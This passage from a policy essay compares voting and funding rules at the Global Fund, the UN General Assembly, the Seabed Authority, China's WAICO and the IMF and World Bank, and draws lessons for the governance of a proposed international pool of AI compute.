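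The board approved these sums unanimously in February 2026. At the same meeting it voted on "catalytic investments", money set aside for purposes that country grants cover poorly, such as regional programmes and lowering the price of medicines. The United States voted against them, and the other 19 members voted in favour. Djoko Kamgain (2026), in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting*, says the United States objected because some of the money pays for advocacy on behalf of groups at high risk of HIV, often under the heading of human rights.

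The vote confirms that the largest donor has no veto. The donors did not vote as a group against the implementers, since nine members of the donor group opposed the United States. The vote also concerned only $260 million of the Fund's core money, about 2.4% of the total available. A vote that did divide the two groups would be a better test of the rule, but members probably settle most such disputes beforehand, as at the GEF.

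Donors can also influence spending by restricting how their money is used. Funding for earmarked and catalytic purposes rose by 29.7% from its original level in the previous period, while country allocations fell. Private donors pledged a record $1.34 billion, and their additional money more than doubled the catalytic budget, to $566 million. Some board members warned that restricted gifts reduce the Fund's flexibility. In October 2026 the board still approved the Malaria Impact Accelerator, which the Global Fund (2026) designed to attract further restricted contributions. Each gift may do good, but as restricted gifts make up more of the total, the Fund allocates a smaller share of its money by formula.

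The implementers have also had to accept an end to some grants. According to the Global Fund (2026), 61 "disease components", each a country's programme against one disease, are due to move off the Fund's support in 35 countries, along with three multi-country programmes. Board members broadly supported setting timetables, which give countries longer to prepare than a sudden cut would, but several worried about the pace. An editorial in Aidspan's *54th Global Fund Board meeting* (2026) argues that the policy transfers risk to African countries whose governments can't afford to take over the programmes or won't pay for the treatment of people they criminalise.

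### One vote and a third of the money

As at the GEF, a large donor seems to have more influence over the biggest question, how much the Fund can spend, through the money it controls than through its single seat. The seat matters more in deciding how the Fund divides what it has. The largest donor has publicly lost on that question, and the formula has kept most of the money going to the countries with the greatest need.

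It is less clear how often the United States uses its money to get its way on other matters. Aidspan's editorial says that American demands for alignment with domestic priorities have become more explicit. Sassmannshausen reports, from unnamed sources, that Mark Dybul, whom the board appointed executive director in October 2026, had strong backing from the US administration. But Dybul had led the Fund from 2013 to 2017, and many members may have wanted him for that reason. *A concept in flux* mentions claims that small groups of powerful states have gained an advantage through formal and informal channels. These accounts are plausible, but none establishes that a threat to withhold money changed a particular decision. Aid budgets were also falling in several countries, so the Fund would have had to make cuts even if its members had agreed on everything.

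Compulsory contributions would reduce this leverage. *Is global health security worth 0.01% of our gross domestic product?* proposes moving the Fund towards them because voluntary donors can always threaten to leave. Contributions worth 0.01% of every country's GDP would raise $11.5 billion a year, enough for the Global Fund and three other health bodies. A compute treaty could fix each contributor's deliveries several years ahead, but it would still need a way to make contributors deliver chips they kept at home.

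Under the Global Fund's bylaws, if the organisation dissolves, its remaining assets go back to the donors for similar purposes. A compute pool with the same clause would return its machines to the states that already had most of the world's chips. Contributors would lose little by letting the pool fail, and dependent states would have good reason to ask for a share of the machines if it closed.

### Who might sit on a board for compute

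A board on this model might give ten votes to contributors and ten to dependent states. Large chip-holding states would have their own contributor seats, and smaller ones would share seats. Dependent states could elect regional members, with separate seats for their universities and for public users such as hospitals. As under the modified double majorities, the United States would have no veto.

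Researchers could vote as users of the pool, but those who judge proposals should not also sit on the board or compete for the same computing hours. This would be hard in AI because many of the best-qualified reviewers work for the companies and states that supply the pool, or get their computing power from them.

Companies present the most serious conflict of interest. A chip maker with a vote could help decide how many chips to buy and which designs suit the pool. A cloud company could vote on the price of the data centres it rents out, and an AI developer on how much compute its rivals receive. Health funds have accepted similar conflicts. Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries, has vaccine makers on its board. At the Global Fund, an executive of the drug company Merck is the alternate for the private-sector seat, and in 2024 another Merck representative chaired the committee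 that oversees ethics. Members must declare their interests before meetings. Some did so in February 2026, and the ethics office decided that none needed to withdraw from any discussion or vote.

Declarations of interest would be a weaker safeguard for a compute pool. The Global Fund can buy many of its medicines from several competing manufacturers, but very few companies make advanced AI chips, so a supplier on the pool's board could have a direct stake in almost every purchase. If it withdrew from all those decisions, it would have little use for its vote.

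National ties would make the problem worse. Most of the leading chip and cloud companies are American. If an American company and an American foundation held the contributors' two non-state seats, they and the US government would have three of the four votes needed to block a decision. A treaty could limit how many of a group's members may come from one country, or it could give companies a seat without a vote. The WHO has such a seat on the Global Fund board, although it knows more about the three diseases than most voting members. With a non-voting seat, companies could advise the pool on what chips can do while the states decided whether to buy them.

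## The record of one state, one vote where a few states hold the means

Each member of the United Nations General Assembly has one vote, even on how much the organisation spends. Dues are compulsory, and the Assembly sets them largely by national income. The United States owes 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. The poorest members owe 0.001% each, or about $34,500 of the $3.45 billion budget for 2026.

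### Who paid and who voted at the UN

A budget needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The mismatch between votes and payments was already wide in 1983, as figures in Kostakos (1989), in *Reforming the United Nations*, show:

| Region | Share of votes | Share of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 32% | 1.6% |
| Asia | 25% | 15.0% |
| Latin America | 21% | 4.2% |
| Eastern Europe | 7% | 16.2% |
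| Western countries | 14% | 63.0% |

The states of Africa, Asia and Latin America together had enough votes to pass any budget, but they paid about 21% of it. Japan paid roughly half of that share.

In December 1985 the UN General Assembly approved a two-year budget of $1.66 billion by 127 votes to 10, with 11 abstentions. The United States and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Japan, West Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom abstained. According to Kostakos, the states that voted against or abstained paid about 80% of the budget.

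This is a very clear case of payers losing to recipients, but the budget at issue grew by only 0.1% in real terms. Although it had almost tripled over the previous decade, before adjusting for inflation, Peter Fromuth of the UN Association of the USA pointed out in *Enhancing UN performance*, a 1985 article for The Christian Science Monitor, that American government spending had grown about as fast. Developing countries had also recently used their votes to pass a decision to reverse the growth of UN salaries. Fromuth still thought the large donors had a fair complaint, because programmes had no end date and the states that authorised them paid little of the cost.

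### The American demand and the settlement of 1986

Four months before that vote, the US Congress had adopted an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum that limited American payments to 20% of the UN's budget, down from 25%, until members had votes on budget matters in proportion to their contributions. Under proportional voting, the four largest Western contributors would have held slightly more than half the votes. They could have blocked a budget but not passed one, because the two-thirds requirement would have remained.

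The UN could not easily comply, because changing the voting rule meant amending the Charter, which requires approval by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Poor states had no reason to vote away their own power. *U.S. Hands on the U.N. Throat*, a Los Angeles Times editorial somewhat sympathetic to the complaint, called weighted voting "poison to most U.N. members". Fromuth warned that reopening the Charter would also invite attacks on the permanent members' veto.

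In 1986 the United States withheld money from the UN mostly for reasons other than the voting rule. It held back $110 million of the $210 million it owed, and only about $42 million of that depended on weighted voting, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN reform vote improves prospect of restored US funding*. General budget cuts in Washington accounted for some of the rest, and the government also objected to mismanagement and what it saw as anti-American bias. One diplomat told the newspaper that the demand for weighted voting was "symbolic".

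A group of 18 experts met 67 times that year without agreeing on a new budget process, and Heritage Foundation's *United Nations Reform* reports that it handed the Assembly three options instead. The reform that the Assembly adopted in December 1986, without a vote, kept the Charter's voting rule and changed the steps that come before it:

1. A year before each budget, the Secretary-General proposes an outline with an estimated total, the priorities and the size of a contingency fund.
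2. The Committee for Programme and Coordination, which then had 21 member states, considers the outline and decides by consensus, so any one of them can hold it up.
3. The Assembly's budget committee, where every member sits, tries to reach the broadest possible agreement before the Assembly decides.
4. Programmes added later draw on the contingency fund, which makes it harder for a majority to keep expanding the budget.

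According to the United Nations' own record of its practice, consensus was used because only it could secure the agreement of the large contributors, who had very little chance of winning a vote. The Assembly also asked for a 15% cut in staff posts and a 25% cut at the most senior levels.

The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the United Nations 41st General Assembly* noted that deciding the budget by consensus gave the United States something close to a veto, but that nothing made the practice binding. Consensus worked fairly well in the first years. The budget for 1988–1989 passed by 146 votes to 1, and the next budget outline passed without a vote. But the majority kept its legal power to outvote the United States, and it passed budgets over American opposition in December 2007 and December 2020.

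A compute pool could divide the question as the settlement does. Its members could agree by consensus on the total chip-hours for the coming year, then allocate them by majority vote. Consensus on the total would need a fallback, such as repeating last year's figure, or a single member could block agreement and leave the pool with nothing to allocate.

Concessions over the budget did not bring in all the money. Kassebaum accepted the reform in 1987 and agreed to modify the amendment, but *Meeting Our U.N. Obligations*, another Los Angeles Times editorial, complained that Congress had voted nothing for the arrears and that its plans for the next year fell more than $100 million short. Congress later agreed to pay old debts only if the American share was lowered, and in 2000 the Assembly cut the ceiling on any one member's dues from 25% to 22% but kept one vote for each member.

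Kostakos describes a 1985 proposal to lower the ceiling much further, gradually reaching 10%, with middle-sized states paying more. That would have made the UN less vulnerable to a single government. A similar ceiling would severely limit the size of a compute pool. If no state could supply more than a quarter of the chips, the United States could add only one unit of compute for every three from other countries. Even if those countries contributed all their compute, the pool would hold only about 37% of the world's total.

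### Withheld dues and withdrawals

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state that owes two full years of dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. The first serious test came in 1964, after the Soviet Union and France had refused to pay for certain peacekeeping operations. The United States wanted the rule enforced against the Soviet Union. The Assembly avoided formal votes for nearly the whole session so that it would not have to decide whether to enforce it, and in 1965 the United States dropped its demand. Smaller states, such as Venezuela, have since lost their votes. A compute pool that threatened to suspend its largest contributor would probably have the same difficulty carrying out the threat.

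Unpaid dues are again a serious problem. Secretary-General António Guterres warned in 2026 of "imminent financial collapse", and the United States planned to pay $725 million towards its debt, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. The Assembly had cut the regular budget by about 7% and abolished about 2,900 posts. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that these cuts can't solve a $4.2 billion payment problem, because a smaller budget still depends on members paying on time.

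Until recently, UN rules made the effects of late payment worse. If a state paid too late in the year for the UN to spend the money, the UN had to give the unspent cash back, as ISHR's *Governments approve major financial reform to alleviate UN cash crisis* explains. The Assembly has changed this. Late delivery would do more harm in a compute pool, because a contributor could supply a whole year's hours in December, when users could absorb only a fraction of them, and still claim to have met its obligation. The treaty should therefore set contributions by the week or month.

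The United States withdrew from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, at the end of 1984, and the United Kingdom and Singapore followed a year later. The US government complained of mismanagement and of a political agenda hostile to the West. Equal votes had helped the majority pursue that agenda, so the voting rule was at least an indirect cause of the US withdrawal.

One state, one vote led more directly to a loss of funding in 2011, when UNESCO's members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. American law forbids payments to any UN agency that does so, and UNESCO lost about 22% of its budget. The United States left in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. Its reasons for the latest withdrawal include Palestine's membership and what it considers a divisive social agenda. Admission votes would carry a similar risk in a compute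 pool, especially if a contributor's export controls already barred a candidate from receiving advanced chips.

The voting rule had much less to do with the American departure from the World Health Organization, which took effect in January 2026. The president's order cited the organization's handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform, political influence and dues that were too high compared with China's. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, where members also have equal votes, in a dispute over how much postal services pay one another to deliver small packets from abroad. Vietnam Post's *UPU member countries reach unanimous agreement on postal remuneration rates* reports that the 192 members then settled the dispute by acclamation, and the United States stayed. By threatening to leave, the United States obtained a change that it could not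 obtain with its one vote.

Weighted votes would probably not have prevented most of these disputes. Congress has also delayed an IMF quota increase for almost three years, even though the United States has a veto there. But equal votes do seem to change the kind of conflict. A large payer at the IMF can stop a major decision it dislikes before it passes, while at the UN it may lose the vote and then withhold its money.

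### Group vetoes at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals there are "the common heritage of mankind". Only a few rich countries had the technology to mine them, so the negotiators faced much the same problem as the founders of a compute pool. They gave every member one vote in the Authority's Assembly and each seat on its smaller Council one vote.

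The United States refused to sign, and a second agreement in 1994 rewrote the mining provisions. Members kept their equal votes in the Assembly, but on budgets and most matters that the Council also handles, the Assembly can now only accept the Council's recommendation or send the matter back.

The Council has 36 seats. Four go to large consumers or importers of the minerals, four to states with the largest investments in seabed mining, and four to countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. Another six go to developing countries with particular interests, such as landlocked states, and members fill the last 18 to balance the regions. For voting, the consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing countries in the other two categories form a fourth chamber.

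When consensus fails, most major decisions need two-thirds of the Council, and a majority in any chamber can block them. Three of the four large investors can therefore stop a proposal that the other 33 members support. No state can do so alone, however much it has invested. The agreement also reserves a consumer seat for the state with the largest economy when the Convention came into force, which was the United States. The five largest contributors to the budget sit on a finance committee that decides by consensus.

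This goes a long way towards protecting the states with money and technology without giving any of them extra votes. Forethought nevertheless suggests, tentatively, that the Authority lost the United States because developing countries would not accept weighted voting in 1994. The sequence of events doesn't support this. President Reagan set out the American objections in January 1982, and decision-making was only one of them. Reagan also wanted:

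- no limits that would discourage mining
- access for American companies, without a monopoly for the Authority's own mining enterprise
- no amendments that could bind the United States without the Senate's consent
- no compulsory transfer of private technology
- no funding for national liberation movements

The 1994 agreement met most of these demands. It removed the production limits and the compulsory technology transfer, and added the group vetoes. The United States signed it that July and took part in the Authority as a provisional member until 1998, but never became a full member, which required a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The foreign relations committee supported the treaty in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it, and 34 senators declared their opposition in 2012, enough to defeat it. They and their allies objected mainly to royalties going to other countries,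 lawsuits and a loss of sovereignty. Some also complained that the United States would have only one vote in the Assembly, so the voting rule was probably one reason among several.

West Germany and the United Kingdom also refused to sign in 1982, but Germany joined in 1994 and the United Kingdom in 1997, under the same rules that the Senate would not accept. France and Japan joined in 1996. Group vetoes were evidently enough for most of the states with mining technology. The United States stayed out, however, and a compute pool would depend on it far more than the Authority does.

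Staying out has also left the United States free to act alone. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Many members consider this illegal, but the Authority cannot stop it. The owner of most of the world's chips could likewise stay out of a pool and act alone unless the cap also bound it.

The Authority's speed depends heavily on whether a proposal passes or fails when members disagree. If its technical commission recommends a company's plan of work, the plan goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, votes to reject it. The Authority has granted about 30 exploration contracts. But regulations for commercial mining and for sharing the proceeds require consensus in the Council, and in mid-2025 members were still negotiating them after more than a decade.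 The pool could use the first procedure for compute requests, so that an application approved by technical reviewers would go ahead unless a large majority of the board voted against it.

### Equal votes in the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has chosen equal votes for its own AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement to create it. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and they include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China's foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members. On 6 November, China's legislature became the first to ratify the agreement. WAICO needs three ratifications to start work.

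In an analysis of the agreement, the legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras writes that all members sit on a Council, which normally meets once a year and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Magliveras mentions no weighting by payment, population or technology, so each member presumably has one vote.

Two-thirds of the members must attend, which is 26 of 38. If all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision. If all 38 voted, it would take 26 votes to pass a decision and 13 to block one, so China would need 12 allies to stop a proposal. Magliveras worries more about the opening period, when the organisation may have only three members and two could take decisions for everyone who joined later.

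Members will pay annual dues according to their class in the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a state's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can also accept money from governments, companies, individuals and international organisations if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. It can earn revenue from joint projects as well.

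WAICO is meant to help members build AI skills, coordinate their standards and encourage open-source software. None of the functions that Magliveras lists involves collecting or allocating compute. The closest is a platform for matching supply with demand. A member with spare data centres might use it to find a customer, but the two would negotiate the deal themselves, and the Council could not order one member, such as China, to give chip-hours to another, such as Lesotho.

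This means China gives up little by offering equal votes. It can lose a vote on technical standards and still keep all its chips, and it has other sources of influence as the host and by far the strongest AI power among the members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* asks whether the organisation will be pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. The voting rule alone doesn't settle this, because a government that relies on Chinese models and training may be reluctant to vote against China.

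The agreement leaves the exact dues, the financial regulations and the chair's powers for the Council to settle, and these details are not yet public. If China pays for most of the organisation, WAICO will become a closer test of equal votes with one dominant contributor, though still over a much smaller resource than a pool of chips.

### The case for equal votes

Supporters of equal votes can point first to legitimacy. Fromuth argued that UN programmes have more credibility in poor countries than most Western donors, because every nation has a vote in the UN. This credibility could matter a great deal for a cap on compute, which would require inspectors to visit data centres and governments to punish their own companies. Governments would find it easier to defend an inspection at home if it were ordered by a body with equal votes than by the states that already own most of the chips.

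Equal votes also protect small states. Under weighted votes, a country with no data centres might have only its basic votes, and no contributor would need its support. At the UN, where votes are equal, 65 of the 193 members can defeat a budget, so even the largest payer needs allies among small states. Membership also gives governments that can't afford many embassies a place to meet all the others. In a pool, equal votes would let dependent states defend the allocation formula without having to persuade a contributor to help them.

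The UN's record is mixed, though rich states often fear that poor states will use one state, one vote to form a permanent majority. Kostakos notes that in the 1980s the Soviet bloc often sided with developing countries on development but with the West on budgets, while political disputes divided the developing countries. Dependent states in a compute pool would all want more compute, but they would compete with one another for each allocation. Contributors could therefore win many votes on distribution by finding partners among them.

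Equal votes may also bring more states under common rules. The Law of the Sea Convention has about 170 parties, and the United States, which has not joined, accepts most of its rules on navigation as binding custom. A cap on compute would need similarly broad consent. The IMF weakens this argument, since it has 191 members despite weighted voting. But states join the IMF for access to loans, whereas a cap would restrict them, so they may want more control in return.

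Equal votes also have the practical advantage of never needing to be updated. A pool that used them would avoid both disputes over how to count chips and long waits for legislatures to approve new weights. New members would know exactly what voting rights they were getting.

Equal votes ignore population. Kostakos cites a 1983 calculation that states with less than 4% of the world's population could form a simple majority in the General Assembly, and states with about 8% could form a two-thirds majority. In a compute pool, India would have the same vote as Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people. A coalition of very small states could in principle vote itself far more compute per person than anyone else received. Writing population into the allocation formula would prevent much of this, as long as changing the formula required more than a simple majority of states.

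## What statistics, surveys and experiments show across organisations

The record of a single institution can't show how much its voting rule mattered, because its task and members also shaped what happened. Comparing many institutions helps, but states choose voting rules to suit their circumstances, and those circumstances also affect the results, so most findings in this field are correlations.

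### Which rules states choose

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, looked for the founding voting rules of 334 organisations that states set up between 1944 and 2005, and found them for 266. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) report in *Decision-making in international organizations* that 44% of these used majority voting with equal votes, 35% required unanimity or consensus, and 18% weighted the votes. The few others had no voting rule when they began.

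An organisation's purpose strongly affects the choice. Blake and Payton estimated how the probability of each rule changes with one characteristic while the others stay fixed:

- Being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted votes by 76 percentage points. Regulating a single commodity raises it by 30 points, and having a great power among the founders by 8.
- A security purpose raises the probability of unanimity by 48 points.
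- Unanimity becomes rare as membership grows. Its probability is about 50% with five founders, 25% with 15 and close to zero above 40, where majority voting is more than 90% likely. These figures are for organisations with no great power among their founders and none of the special purposes above.

Blake and Payton argue that a bank needs large depositors and a commodity body needs the largest producers. Those states know they are indispensable and ask for more votes as a condition of joining, though they may accept a veto instead. When bauxite producers formed an association, Australia was the only developed country among the founders, and the others agreed to unanimity so that it would join.

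A compute pool would have features that favour each of the three voting rules. It would need a few large contributors, as a bank does, which favours weighted votes. Many governments would regard advanced AI as a security matter, which favours unanimity, and a membership of more than 100 states favours majority voting. The bank effect is the largest of the three, so weighted votes are probably the most likely outcome if contributors treat the pool mainly as a fund. If they treat it mainly as part of a security treaty, the data are much less informative, because few security bodies have so many members.

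The dataset records only one rule per organisation, for routine policy decisions in the body where all members sit. It leaves out special majorities for amendments and the rules of smaller boards. The Seabed Authority would presumably count as a majority-voting body, even though group vetoes on its Council protect the mining states. The percentages also give a five-state organisation the same weight as the IMF, and half the organisations had fewer than ten founders. Blake and Payton did not test Posner and Sykes's prediction that groups mixing rich and poor states choose stricter rules.

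States that accept a weak position often get some other protection. Daßler and colleagues found exit clauses in 57% of treaties that use majority voting with equal votes, but in 41% of those that require unanimity, where each member already has a veto. Such safeguards were also more common where members differed more in power. It would therefore not be unusual for dependent states to ask for a legal protection in return for accepting weighted votes, though they would need something more useful to them than a right to leave.

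### Whether majority voting produces more decisions

Sommerer and colleagues counted tens of thousands of decisions made by 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. They measured how fast each organisation's output grew, because some issue a handful of decisions a year and others issue hundreds. They compared this growth with an index of how far states had given up their individual vetoes, which is lowest under unanimity and highest under simple majority.

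Giving up vetoes was associated with faster growth in the number of decisions over the long run, but not reliably in the short run. The Lisbon Treaty, for example, extended majority voting in the European Union in 2009. Between 2010 and 2011, the EU's score on the long-run measure rose by 0.04, equivalent to about 120 more decisions. Other things changed in the EU in those years, so the treaty may not explain the whole increase.

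The result supports the theory that vetoes hinder decision-making, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the IMF's rule and the General Assembly's. The index treats weighted and equal voting alike because both remove the individual veto from most members. Counting decisions also doesn't measure their quality. A compute board that approved 500 small requests would score higher than one that agreed on a fair formula and then had little left to decide.

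The same problem affects a more surprising finding, that organisations which gave more authority to independent staff or courts produced fewer decisions. Sommerer and colleagues suggest that states may spend time monitoring the staff, or that the staff may be taking decisions that states used to take. In a pool, having staff take those decisions would be an advantage, because states would not have to meet about every request. Total chip-hours delivered on time would be a better measure of the pool's performance than the number of board votes.

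Admitting charities, companies and experts to meetings had no clear effect by itself on how many decisions organisations made. It was associated with more decisions where states had largely given up their vetoes, and with fewer where they had kept them. Outside groups can supply information and support for a proposal, but this presumably helps little when one unconvinced government can still block it.

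### Whether large shareholders steer loans

Researchers have studied the IMF's loans more closely than those of almost any other international body. *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics* (Copelovitch and Powers, 2021) describes two findings that most specialists had come to accept. Countries that matter politically to the United States get more or larger loans, or easier conditions, and so do countries serving a temporary term on the UN Security Council.

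The Security Council finding, associated with Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm, James Vreeland and others, comes from an unusually good test. Ten of the Council's 15 seats rotate, so a country can gain political value for a short time and then lose it. Its economy may change little over that time, and its IMF quota doesn't depend on the seat. If the IMF gives it better terms while it holds the seat, the most likely reason is that powerful governments want its vote at the UN. Researchers disagree about whether anyone strikes an explicit bargain. Seats also aren't assigned at random, since a government that campaigns for one may be seeking closer relations with large donors at the same time.

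Copelovitch and Powers challenge the first finding. Most earlier studies measured a country's closeness to the United States by how often the two voted alike in the General Assembly. Between 1981 and 2017, a borrower's distance from the United States on this measure had a correlation of only −0.07 with the size of its loan and −0.03 with the strictness of the loan's conditions. Copelovitch and Powers then measured closeness by shared treaties and shared memberships of international organisations. In some of these tests the effect reversed, and countries further from the United States were more likely to get a programme. A borrower's average closeness to the IMF's five largest shareholders often explained lending just as well as its closeness to the United States alone.

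This weakens the claim that the United States runs the IMF by itself, but the large shareholders may still steer it together. Near-zero correlations across all borrowers are also weak evidence against favouritism in a few important cases.

The broadest comparison is Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, which covers more than 60 organisations and reaches back to 1920. It asks whether money goes to countries with formal ties to the most powerful members. For the IMF and the World Bank these are the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, and for the UN they are the five permanent members of the Security Council. The results for 2010–2023 were:

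| Source of money | Share going to countries with a defence alliance or free trade agreement with the powerful members | Those recipients' share of the population of all developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| IBRD | 82% | 53% |
| IMF | 68% | 6% |
| IDA | 35% | 39% |
| UN system | 52% | 87% |

The IMF row is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. The last column appears to count only allied countries that received money. Few countries borrow from the IMF in a given period, and those that do are often small, so we would expect a low figure even without favouritism.

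The regressions are better evidence because they adjust for the size of each country's economy and population. A country with a G7 defence alliance received about 80% more from the IBRD than a similar country without one, and about 177% more from the IMF. Druschke and Nievas found no such link for IDA or the UN.

They also compared lending in the five years before and after elections that changed the government. When the outgoing government had close ties to the G7, IBRD lending fell by about 36% relative to other changes of government, but much of that gap came from increased lending to countries whose outgoing governments had not been close to the G7. In a simpler before-and-after comparison, the relative fall was about a third and came from the countries that had lost a government close to the G7. The estimates for the IMF were too imprecise to use.

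Druschke and Nievas conclude that linking votes to money lets large shareholders favour their friends, but their results suggest that the lack of an allocation formula may be what allows this. IDA also gives more votes to members that pay more, and the same World Bank staff run it, yet it showed no significant favouritism in the main tests. Unlike the IBRD, IDA has a formula, based mainly on population, income and a rating of each country's performance, that largely determines what each country gets. If the formula explains the difference, a compute pool could do more to prevent favouritism by adopting one than by changing its voting rules.

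The UN result is also less solid than it first appears. When Druschke and Nievas compared each country only with itself over time, closer ties to the permanent members were associated with more UN money. Each additional cooperation agreement a country had signed with those members in the previous five years was associated with about 2.6% more, compared with 1.5% more from the IBRD for an agreement with the G7. Druschke and Nievas regard this as a different question from whether the UN favours some countries over others, which is fair, but the finding still makes it hard to claim that equal votes keep politics out of spending.

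### How 17% of the votes can be enough

Even where favouritism is real, vote shares may not cause it. The United States had about 17% of the IMF's votes in the 1990s, far too few to pass or block an ordinary loan. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, attributes US influence to what happens before the board meets.

Only the IMF's managing director can propose a loan to the board. The staff have already negotiated the terms with the borrower by then, so the board can't amend them, and it nearly always approves them unanimously. A government that wants to change a loan must therefore influence the proposal while the staff are still writing it. The United States can do this better than any other government because the Fund is in Washington and the US has far more officials, embassies and financial information. Other members mostly let it do this because they rarely expect to disagree.

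Stone studied IMF programmes from 1992 to 2002 and measured how many policy areas each programme's conditions covered. American influence reduced that number, but only for countries that were important to the United States and in enough trouble to ask for its help. In ordinary cases, IMF staff had wide discretion. This could be why tests that average over all borrowers find so little American influence.

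Other shareholders' experience also suggests that votes are not the main source of this influence. Stone reports that France and Britain intervened on behalf of some former colonies in Africa. Elsewhere, the United States rebuffed G7 members that tried to do the same, including Japan in Indonesia and South Korea. Japan's votes did little to help it against the United States, which had better access to the staff.

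Stone argues that the other members tolerate American interference because it keeps the United States committed to the Fund, but that they would stop tolerating it if it happened too often. Stone thought the United States was already overusing its position. Stone's later book concludes more bluntly that the United States "runs the show", according to PONARS Eurasia's *Controlling Institutions*.

Druschke and Nievas give a recent example of how this might work. In September 2025 Argentina's governing party lost a local election in Buenos Aires, and financial markets fell. On 22 September the US Treasury Secretary called Argentina an important partner. The next day President Trump expressed support and the World Bank announced that it would speed up its aid to Argentina. The head of the IMF soon indicated agreement with American priorities. Both institutions may have had their own reasons for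 helping, and Druschke and Nievas call the case anecdotal.

Informal influence is a particular danger for the kind of pool that the records of the Global Fund and the Seabed Authority seem to support. If expert reviewers judge requests and the board can reject their advice only by a large majority, a contributor gains more by influencing the reviewers than by winning votes. Most people able to judge a request for advanced chips work in the contributing states. A treaty could require the staff to publish each request, the reasons for each recommendation, and any contact with governments about it. It could also place the secretariat outside the largest contributor's capital. Neither would stop a determined superpower, but both would make interference easier for other members to notice.

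### Who pays, and who directs the money

Voting rules also affect how members share the costs. At the IMF, buying 1% of the votes costs the poorest fifth of countries 26 times as much, relative to their GDP, as it costs the richest fifth. Druschke and Nievas present this gap as unfair pricing, but part of it arises because a vote costs every country the same, so 1% of the votes costs a small economy a larger share of its GDP. In a compute pool with contribution-weighted voting, a state with very few chips could likewise win a noticeable share of the votes only by giving up most of its computing power.

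Equal votes helped poor states reduce their UN dues, but slowly. Minimum payments fell heavily on very small economies. The General Assembly lowered the minimum share to 0.01% of the budget in 1978, but in 1989 the ten smallest economies still paid about 17 times as much of their GDP as the G7 did. The Assembly cut the minimum again in 1998, to 0.001%. Druschke and Nievas attribute both cuts to the poor states' voting strength. The United States also got its dues reduced around the same time. It had only one vote, but it could bargain with its large debt to the UN.

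Large donors can avoid an equal vote by giving money for purposes they choose, which aid officials call earmarking. UN members together approve the budgets funded by compulsory dues, but voluntary contributions need no such approval, and a donor can earmark one for a specific programme and place. The political scientist Erin Graham, whose work Druschke and Nievas cite, argues that funding rules are part of how an organisation is governed and not a technical detail.

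Between 2010 and 2023 the UN system spent about 0.05% of world GDP in developing countries, according to Druschke and Nievas. Compulsory dues, including those for peacekeeping, came to between 0.014% and 0.017% of world GDP over roughly the same period, so they would have covered only about a third of that spending even if the UN had spent them all in developing countries. Excluding peacekeeping, compulsory dues have fallen from 0.011% of world GDP in 1970–1990 to 0.007% in 2020–2024. The World Health Organization, where each member has one vote, has likewise long depended on voluntary contributions for most of its money.

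This fits the idea that donors bypass equal voting, but doesn't prove it. Not every voluntary contribution is earmarked, and donors may earmark for reasons unrelated to voting rules, such as showing results to the public at home. Donors have also increased restricted gifts to the Global Fund, where as a group they can already block any decision.

A contributor to a compute pool could earmark hours for an ally or a project it liked. Refusing earmarked hours would waste compute that some dependent state could use. But if they counted towards a contributor's votes or its required contribution, every contributor would have a reason to earmark as many as possible, and the formula would apply to fewer and fewer hours. The treaty could allow earmarked hours only on top of the required contribution and give no votes for them.

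### Alternatives outside the organisation

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy has compared the IMF and the World Bank to study whether voting shares change faster where members have alternatives. The two institutions have almost the same members and similar rules. A country that wants a development loan can try regional banks, foreign governments or private lenders, but a country in a currency crisis has few substitutes for the IMF. Lipscy argues that the World Bank has therefore had to adjust its voting shares more readily than the IMF to keep rising powers involved.

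The comparison is fairly clean because the two institutions are alike in so many other ways, but it covers only two cases, and China's present position doesn't fit the pattern well. China has a slightly larger share of the votes at the IMF than at the IBRD, although it has become a major lender itself and hardly needs the Bank. An alternative may give a state bargaining power only if the state still cares enough about gaining influence in the old institution to bargain for it.

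Researchers also disagree about whether the largest member gains power inside an organisation from being able to act outside it. Stone thinks it does, because the other members make concessions to keep it from acting alone. Copelovitch and Powers think this ability limits American influence within the IMF, even though it gives the United States more influence over a crisis as a whole. The United States can lend to a country directly, or its central bank can supply dollars, and other members often want it to do so before the Fund commits its own money.

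World trade shows the effect of outside options more clearly. When some members of the old trade agreement, the GATT, resisted new commitments in the 1990s, Forethought recounts that the major trading powers planned to leave and sign a new treaty creating the World Trade Organization, instead of trying to outvote them. Any state that wanted to keep its access to the major powers' markets had to follow, so equal votes in the GATT did not protect the smaller members.

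Holders of most of the world's chips could likewise leave a pool whose decisions they disliked, set up another and invite only the states that accepted its terms. Dependent states would be better protected if the treaty on the cap recognised only one pool, so that contributors couldn't leave it and keep the benefits of the cap.

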